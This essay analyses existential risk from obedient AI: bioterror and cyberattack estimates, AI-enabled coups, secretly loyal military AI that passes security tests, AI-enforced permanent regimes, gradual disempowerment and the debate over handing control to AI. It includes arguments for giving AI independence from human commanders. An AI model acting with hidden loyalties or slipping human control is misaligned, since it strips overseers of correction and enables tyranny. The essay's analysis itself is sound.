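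*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers using historical cases as well as expert judgement. It supposes that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the rise in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That would be a terrible disaster, but it would kill only about one person in 6,000.

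### The cyber record of 2026

Cyberattacks are the best evidence so far of what happens when attackers and defenders both have capable AI. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Their tools worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

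The best models can now break into a simulated network even when it is well defended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's solution cost $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The institute tested the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not show they could evade a capable security team.

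Defenders have used similar models to find flaws before attackers do. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. The flaws could in theory have let an attacker control a web server without a password, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass attacks. The British government has also used AI to search its own code in a pilot that found hundreds of possible problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual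 Review*.

The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence is not yet mature. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the agency thinks AI will eventually be the best defence against such attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts the same order, but attacks could do great damage in the years before defenders catch up. After a large AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, many online benefits systems were still unavailable on the fifth day.

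The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant attacks in its 2026 annual review, down from 204 in the previous one, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. Stronger defences or a change in what the agency counts might explain the fall. The previous review covered the year to August, so if the 2026 review did too, it doesn't include the rise that began in September.

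All of this is good evidence that AI can increase serious harm and that competent defenders can prevent much of it, but it is weak evidence for or against a risk of extinction. People can rebuild a network after an attack, and an attack on computers kills only by disrupting something else, such as a hospital or a power grid. The attackers mostly wanted money, secrets or disruption, and according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals. Successful repairs to PHP also don't show that people could stop a self-spreading organism, which nobody can switch off.

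### Refusals, vetted users and open models

Developers try to preserve the defenders' lead by controlling who can use their strongest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. OpenAI also vets users who want wider access to its models' cyber abilities. A hospital's security team can then get help testing its own network that a criminal would be refused.

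This works only until someone releases an equally capable open model, which anyone can download and alter. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have retrained open models for their own purposes.

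Six months is plenty of time to fix a known software flaw and persuade careful organisations to install the patch, but Covid-19 vaccines took longer than that even with enormous funding. The most hopeful forecast about epidemics, the 0.4% figure, assumed that leading models would stay private. It is less reassuring when open models can do what leading models did six months earlier. DNA screening does not depend on models staying private, because an attacker with any model still has to get the materials.

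### Resilience and protective uses of AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when it works. They argue against relying on keeping powerful models in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build them is widespread and costs are falling. Such a policy would therefore require extraordinary international control, and it might still fail suddenly. They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage from attacks and recovering from them, whoever has the technology.

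One of their examples is a request for a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so refusing such requests would block a lot of honest work and prevent little crime. Email filters and secure browsers have access to more of the context and protect people whichever model wrote the message. By the same reasoning, a DNA supplier, a disease-monitoring service and a well-ventilated building can each stop an attack after an AI has helped to plan it.

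Their case is strong for harms that vary in size, because people can learn from a small fraud or outbreak before a large one. It is weaker for a first attack that could kill everyone, because there might be no survivors to recover from it. Their case also depends on AI spreading slowly. The US has had about eight decades to adjust to nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while people still think and vote at their usual speed. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace.

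People can build for resilience without knowing which forecast is right, and cooperative AI can help them do it sooner. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up the uses of AI that reduce existential risk, including tools that improve judgement and forecasting, help rivals negotiate, or address particular dangers, for example by detecting new pathogens. Speeding up a defence can help even if it would have been invented anyway, because the order of inventions matters. If AI makes a weapon possible in 2032 and a defence possible in 2034, moving the defence forward by three years removes the two-year period in which the weapon is possible and the defence is not.

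MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such tools are worth building early, but warn against leaving every problem to future AI. Some dangers may arrive before the systems that could address them. An agreement to share power is also easier to reach while nobody knows who will be ahead.

### Total risk and added risk

Cooperative AI can make the world safer even if the remaining probability of an existential catastrophe is uncomfortably high. The total risk includes catastrophes that would have happened without AI. The added risk is the total minus what the risk would have been without AI, so it is negative if AI prevents more risk than it causes. The numbers below are illustrative probabilities for one century.

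| World | Older causes | New causes from AI | Total | Difference from no capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capable AI | 2% | 0% | 2% | None |
| Cooperative AI that mostly helps defence | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | −0.5 points |
| Cooperative AI that mostly helps attack | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4% | +2 points |
| Uncooperative AI | 2% | 10% | 12% | +10 points |

People need the total to decide how much to spend on shelters, but to decide whether to build capable AI, they need the difference from a stated alternative. In the third row, for example, cooperative AI is worse than no capable AI but far better than AI that disobeys.

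The LEAP experts do not seem to expect rapid AI progress to greatly reduce the other risks of a global catastrophe by 2100. With rapid progress, their median forecasts are 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for an AI-related one, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the AI-related forecast is 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI accounts for roughly 30% of the total in that case, which implies a total of about 7% and again leaves about 5%. Splitting medians this way is imprecise. Still, the similarity is surprising, since better vaccines and earlier warnings ought to reduce some of the other risks.

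Part of the explanation may be how forecasters classify disasters. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. A forecaster who thinks this way might count a war as AI-related even if it would have happened without AI. The AI-related figure would then overstate the risk that AI adds. That figure also includes AI takeover, so the risk added by cooperative AI should be lower still.

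The comparison can also change with time. Suppose that older causes carry an extinction risk of 0.02% a year, and that cooperative AI halves this but brings a one-time risk of 1% while people learn to defend themselves against new weapons. After 50 years, AI has added half a percentage point of risk. After 100 years the two effects cancel out, and after 200 years AI has reduced the total risk by one percentage point. A forecast that stops at 2050 would include nearly all of the added risk but little of the reduction.

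Protection can also create risks. If a government used AI to watch everyone closely, and this lowered the risk of extinction by half a percentage point but raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship by a full point, existential risk would go up overall.

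## Permanent loss of control without mass death

A government that used AI to watch everyone might stay in power permanently without killing anybody. This outcome belongs in the second term of the formula for total risk, which covers existential outcomes with no earlier catastrophe. Remote islands and natural resistance make extinction very hard to cause, but they wouldn't prevent this outcome, because the people they protect would live under the same government. Christiano thought failures of this general kind were more likely than mass death, and most of the safety leaders at the February 2026 summit wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to take power. With cooperative AI, humanity could lose control suddenly, if a small group seized power, or slowly, as states and companies stopped needing people.

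### Replacing the people who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but many of them held back. Lawmakers climbed over fences to get in and voted against martial law, which ended about six hours after it began. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the end of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

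Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse in this way. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that obedient AI could end this dependence, even in established democracies. A head of state could fill military and government posts with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build military robots that pass the army's security tests but are secretly loyal to her, and use them for a coup once the army has deployed them. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to become strong enough to take over. These systems all count as cooperative, including the secretly loyal robots.

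Suppose a coup needs the obedience of 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 obey is about 0.6%. If AI fills 90 of the posts and always obeys, the chance rises to about 60%. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent. If everyone expects the coup to succeed, nearly all of them may go along with it, but one regiment's refusal can also lead others to refuse. AI systems that always obey would not join them.

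In *Against Against Handover*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes the same point about workers, whom a tyrant needs to keep the economy running. He doubts that spreading AI widely would solve the problem, because even if everyone owned an equal share of the AI that ran the economy, the armed forces would still have to take orders from someone.

The danger depends on how much of the state's work AI already does. Armies in 2026 still consist mostly of people. A president who wanted an army of obedient machines would need years to build it, and legislators, judges and officers could notice the attempt. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments use that time to build AI that refuses to help with coups, audit AI for secret loyalties, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army used four suppliers and one had built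 in a secret loyalty, the other three suppliers' systems could resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the supply chain for chips across democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls them all.

These measures would do more against a company than against an elected president, who already commands the army lawfully and could order the refusals removed. As long as a person has to carry out that order, that person can refuse.

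### What the forecast of democratic decline covers

The LEAP panel has forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040, which bears on this first step. Two of them, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) will also be authoritarian by then. The median expert also gives a 5% chance that the total reaches five or more. Those who expected higher totals argued that rapid progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

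This would be a drastic change. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 and classes those at 4 or below as authoritarian. The United States scored 7.85 in 2024, so it would have to lose nearly half its score.

The predicted outcome would still fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If two of the eight countries became authoritarian, the other six would not have. Countries also recover from authoritarian rule. Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in 1975, then called an election in 1977 and lost it. Spain, Brazil and South Korea all became democracies after more than 20 years of authoritarian rule. The question also covers democratic decline from any cause, so an elected leader who shut down newspapers would count even if AI played little part.

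The drop from 25% to 5% means that one more authoritarian country is five times less likely. If the same factor applied to each further country, the chance of all eight democracies falling by 2040 would be about 0.002%. That is probably too low, because a single cause could bring down several democracies at once. The estimate also leaves out conquest. A state with a decisive lead in AI could subdue the others while they were still democracies, and a count of national failures would not show the danger until it was too late.

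### From one country to the world

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not lead to world rule, but a lead in AI might be more decisive because it can grow. If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce 99% of the total after about 24 years. If its output doubled every year, it would reach that share in less than nine years.

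But even a very large share of the world's output wouldn't guarantee control. A rival with 1% of that output and one working missile submarine could still threaten the leader's cities, unless the leader had also found a reliable defence. The leader would also have to stay ahead, and the best public models lead open ones by only about three months. A three-month lead is an advantage of about 7% at 30% growth a year, but an eightfold advantage if capabilities double every month. This step therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves once it does most of the research itself.

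Nearly all of humanity could lose its influence without anyone conquering the whole world, because a few AI-run dictatorships could divide it among them. Rivalry might eventually bring one of them down, or they might help one another stay in power, as Russia did in 1849 when it sent an army to help Austria crush a revolution in Hungary.

### Making a regime last

The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting that long, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. A regime would need a yearly risk of about one in ten million to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years.

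In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI could reduce the risk that much. A regime's founders could leave a very detailed record of what they want, perhaps including simulations of their own minds that later systems could consult. Computers can copy such a record without errors, and AI could check every new system against it and reset any that had drifted. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military power backed such an institution, it could pursue its founders' goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

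| What has ended dictatorships | What obedient AI could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Keep following the ruler's recorded wishes | The record does not cover a new situation |
| Soldiers or officials change sides | Do their jobs | The people who maintain the AI change sides |
| The public revolts | Discover plans early and police the streets | The rebels find a gap in the surveillance |
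| A foreign power invades | Defend a state with no strong rivals | Rivals remain, or the state splits |
| Beliefs change over generations | Compare new systems with the original record | The original contains a mistake |

The copying part of the argument is strong. If a regime keeps three copies of a record and each has a 1% chance of damage between checks, the chance that most are damaged is about 0.03%. With 11 copies, it is less than one in two billion. These figures assume that copies are damaged independently, but a skilled saboteur might damage many at once. Copying would also preserve a bad instruction as reliably as a good one.

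The political part is weaker. AI that obeys one ruler will obey the next if the first allows it, and a later ruler might want to give power back. If each new ruler had a 10% chance of giving it back, the chance that 20 in a row would keep it would be only 12%. A ruler who wanted the regime to last forever would have to forbid any successor to change the system, or live for a very long time. Some rulers would surely try, but others might not care what happened centuries after their death, and their regimes would be terrible but would eventually end.

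Whether anyone can make power permanent matters more in the long run than how often people seize it. Suppose a world government of elected leaders has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 2% chance each year of ending. Over many centuries, the world would spend about 5% of the time under dictatorship. If dictatorships never ended, the chance that the world was under one would reach 63% after a thousand years and keep rising. Alexander similarly writes that the defenders of freedom have to win every time, while a would-be dictator has to win only once.

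The three steps multiply, and the inputs below, for this century, are only illustrations.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes a leading AI power | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| It goes on to control the world | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Its rule becomes permanent | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.6% | 7.5% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A group that had taken over a leading power because it had better AI than anyone else would be in a much stronger position than the average dictator. The later steps should therefore be more probable than the history of dictatorships suggests, which is a reason to think the low column is too low. The high column is also doubtful, because it assumes that rivals, nuclear weapons and later generations of rulers would all be weak obstacles, and there is little evidence for that.

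### When institutions stop needing people

People influence companies, governments and culture even if they never vote or protest. Companies need them as workers and customers, governments need their taxes and military service, and songs, religions and political ideas survive only if people pass them on. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this need is a large part of what keeps all three serving people. As AI takes over the work, the need fades. Voting and consumer choice remain, but they weaken too, because those who own the economy can buy political influence and AI can shape what voters believe. Losing influence in one area therefore makes it harder to defend the others.

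Countries that depend on oil revenue provide a rough comparison. A government that gets most of its money from oil doesn't have to ask taxpayers for it, and many political scientists think this is one reason so many oil states are undemocratic. Norway is the best-known exception. Its democratic institutions were already old when it discovered its largest early oil field in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. People whose institutions are already strong may be able to keep them after their government stops depending on them for money.

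Pensioners are another reason to doubt that people must be useful to have influence. Most do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. But these societies still need almost everyone younger, and taking away pensioners' votes would alarm millions of workers and soldiers. Pensioners would lose that protection if no one's work mattered.

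Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how companies might bring about this loss of control in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives his own views. He imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts, allocates money and makes goods better than even AI-assisted people could. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong reason to stop interfering. If this happened everywhere, competition would take control of the economy away from people, and markets might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

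How long this takes depends on how much faster such companies grow. Suppose companies that run themselves start with 1% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while those that wait for human decisions grow by 5%. The first group would overtake the second after about 99 years, which would give several generations time to change the rules. With growth rates of 50% and 25%, it would take about 25 years.

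If AI is cooperative, these companies would still belong to people and would pay out their profits if the owners asked, which is the biggest difference from a takeover. However, a company might fall behind if its owner took the money out or insisted on approving decisions, so owners could keep the right to give orders but not dare to use it. Most people also have no such right. The *World Inequality Report* put the poorest half of humanity's share of all wealth at 2% in 2021, so dividends would not replace wages as a source of influence for them.

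### How a slow loss could end in extinction

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that an economy run by machines could eventually kill everyone, even if nobody wanted it to. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* imagines companies that automate their management and then trade mostly with one another. They produce so much so quickly that regulators can't keep up. People benefit at first, but the companies later use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch later called this process "industrial dehumanisation" and went to work on AI for health care, an industry that has a reason to keep human bodies alive.

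Some of his examples could happen more easily than others. In 1970 the geochemist Wallace Broecker calculated that burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would use up less than 3% of the oxygen in the air. Heat is a more realistic danger. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If that rate grew by 10% a year and the energy came from sources such as nuclear fusion, the waste heat would reach a tenth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs after about 67 years, enough to make much of the planet unbearable.

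People would notice such heat decades before it killed them, and cooperative AI would stop if its owners told it to. Governments have stopped a profitable industry from damaging the planet before. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, which has begun to recover. But those gases were a small part of the economy, and manufacturers could find substitutes. In Critch's story, governments would have to restrain nearly all of industry at once, including the factories that supply their armies. For humanity to go extinct, governments would have to fail at this for decades while the danger became obvious, which seems much less likely than the loss of influence that comes before it.

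In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, in which one event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption each make society less able to cope with the others. Eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

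Small weaknesses can add up quickly. Suppose a society depends on five systems, such as power, payments and food distribution, and collapses if a shock knocks out at least three. If each system independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of collapse is about 0.12%. If accumulated damage raises each system's chance of failing to 30%, the chance of collapse is 16%, about 140 times as high.

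Kasirzadeh's argument gives good reason to expect collapses to become more likely, and cooperative AI would not prevent this, because people can order every harm on her list. Her argument gives less reason to think a collapse would be permanent. If millions of people survived with their books and farms, Rodriguez's arguments for recovery would still apply. But the accumulated harms could reduce Q after any other catastrophe, because a society that distrusts its government and cannot repair its own machines would recover more slowly.

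### Would cooperative AI warn people in time?

If AI is on people's side, it should tell them when they are losing control and help them stop it, whereas a hostile AI would hide the loss. Any citizen could ask an AI whether a new law would weaken their position, and any shareholder could have one monitor the company's AI and vote at shareholder meetings.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI system follow its operator's intentions is not enough. An AI that works for a tax office or a company gives that institution more power to do whatever it already has a reason to do, and warnings don't change those reasons. Suppose a pension fund's AI tells the fund's manager that handing companies over to machines will leave people powerless in 30 years. The manager may believe the warning and still ignore it, because savers will move their money next year if the fund keeps people in charge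 and falls behind its competitors.

People in the AI industry already seem to behave a little like this, without having needed an AI to warn them. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said in a lecture that the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said this was because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI company who called rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" but could see no other option once superintelligence exists.

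People may also stop understanding what they would have to control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. An honest AI adviser could explain any one decision in simple terms, but a person would not have time to check ten thousand a day.

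But if most governments would accept limits on automation provided that others did too, AI advisers could also help them write an agreement and detect cheating. That makes the objection strong for losses that almost everybody would regret, such as Critch's overheated planet. It is weaker where a powerful minority gains, because the minority's AI will help it resist the agreement. The timing of the warnings also matters. While armies, power stations and parliaments still depend on people, as the National Assembly in Seoul did in 2024, people who understand the danger can do something about it. If an accurate warning comes twenty years after the last soldier has retired, people might no longer be able to act on it.

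### Giving up control on purpose

Some people think humanity should deliberately hand over control to AI, and AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. Madison Mills reported in Axios (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026) that some Anthropic employees agree that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems that are safe. They argue that once AI has proved better than anyone at curing diseases and preventing disasters, more people will die if it isn't allowed to decide. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

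Leaders at rival companies had already objected. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency was "a terrible sales pitch".

Dario Amodei, whose past remarks Mills had cited, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the argument against them applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished AI that governs from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, according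 to Castro.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, whose passengers still choose where to go, but less clear for a finance ministry. If AI forecasts the revenue, drafts the budget, answers the legislators' questions and checks the results, it has only completed tasks, but the minister may be unable to do anything except sign. Kulveit's argument is about this kind of transfer, which can happen without anyone proposing that AI should govern. Mills also reports that Amodei has spoken of "many cases" where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. That commitment is harder to keep when competitors don't share it.

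Alexander defends a handover on liberal grounds. He rejects the view that AI should replace people or override their interests. But he regards the state as a service provider, and if robot legislators could keep order and share out wealth better than human ones, he sees no more reason to object to them than to robot refuse collectors. He also argues that whoever commands an obedient army can seize power with it, so it may be safer to give the AI some independence from every human commander. The two dangers in this section therefore conflict, because making an AI independent enough that no president can misuse it also prevents any president from fully controlling it.

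Teslo answers that people would lose self-determination even if the AI treated them well, and asks at what point most of humanity would have consented. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI at all.

Some transfers of power are easy to reverse. Britain's government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, but Parliament can take it back with an ordinary law, so this delegation is not disempowerment, however much the Bank decides. Denmark went much further in 1660, when an assembly of nobles, clergy and townsmen, under pressure, made the monarchy hereditary and let the king write a new constitution, which he used to make himself absolute ruler. Danes did not regain a share of power until 1848, a year of revolutions, when a crowd marched to the palace in Copenhagen and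 the king gave way. Unlike a king, an AI government would not need obedient subjects, so they could regain power only if it had orders to return it on request or if they had kept some means of forcing it to.

A handover to cooperative AI becomes irrevocable only if the people entitled to control it tell it to ignore all later orders, or if they come to depend on it so completely that taking back control would be ruinous. The second is more likely, since few parliaments would vote for the first. Even an irrevocable handover might turn out well, and whether it would then count as an existential catastrophe depends on one's values. Suppose the chance of an irrevocable handover is 10%, and in half of those cases people go on to live in freedom and comfort under an AI they can never remove. Someone who counts any permanent loss of influence as existential, as the definition used here does, would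 add 10 percentage points to the total risk. Someone who accepts Alexander's view of that outcome would add 5, because they would exclude the cases where people live well.

Neither figure can be based on what AI workers want. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Public opposition makes a deliberate handover less likely while governments still answer to voters, but it would do less to prevent a drift into dependence on AI. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no stable alternative to it, short of not building superintelligence. If he is right, the chance of losing control depends more on whether anyone finds a way to keep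 people in charge that survives competition than on how many people favour a handover.
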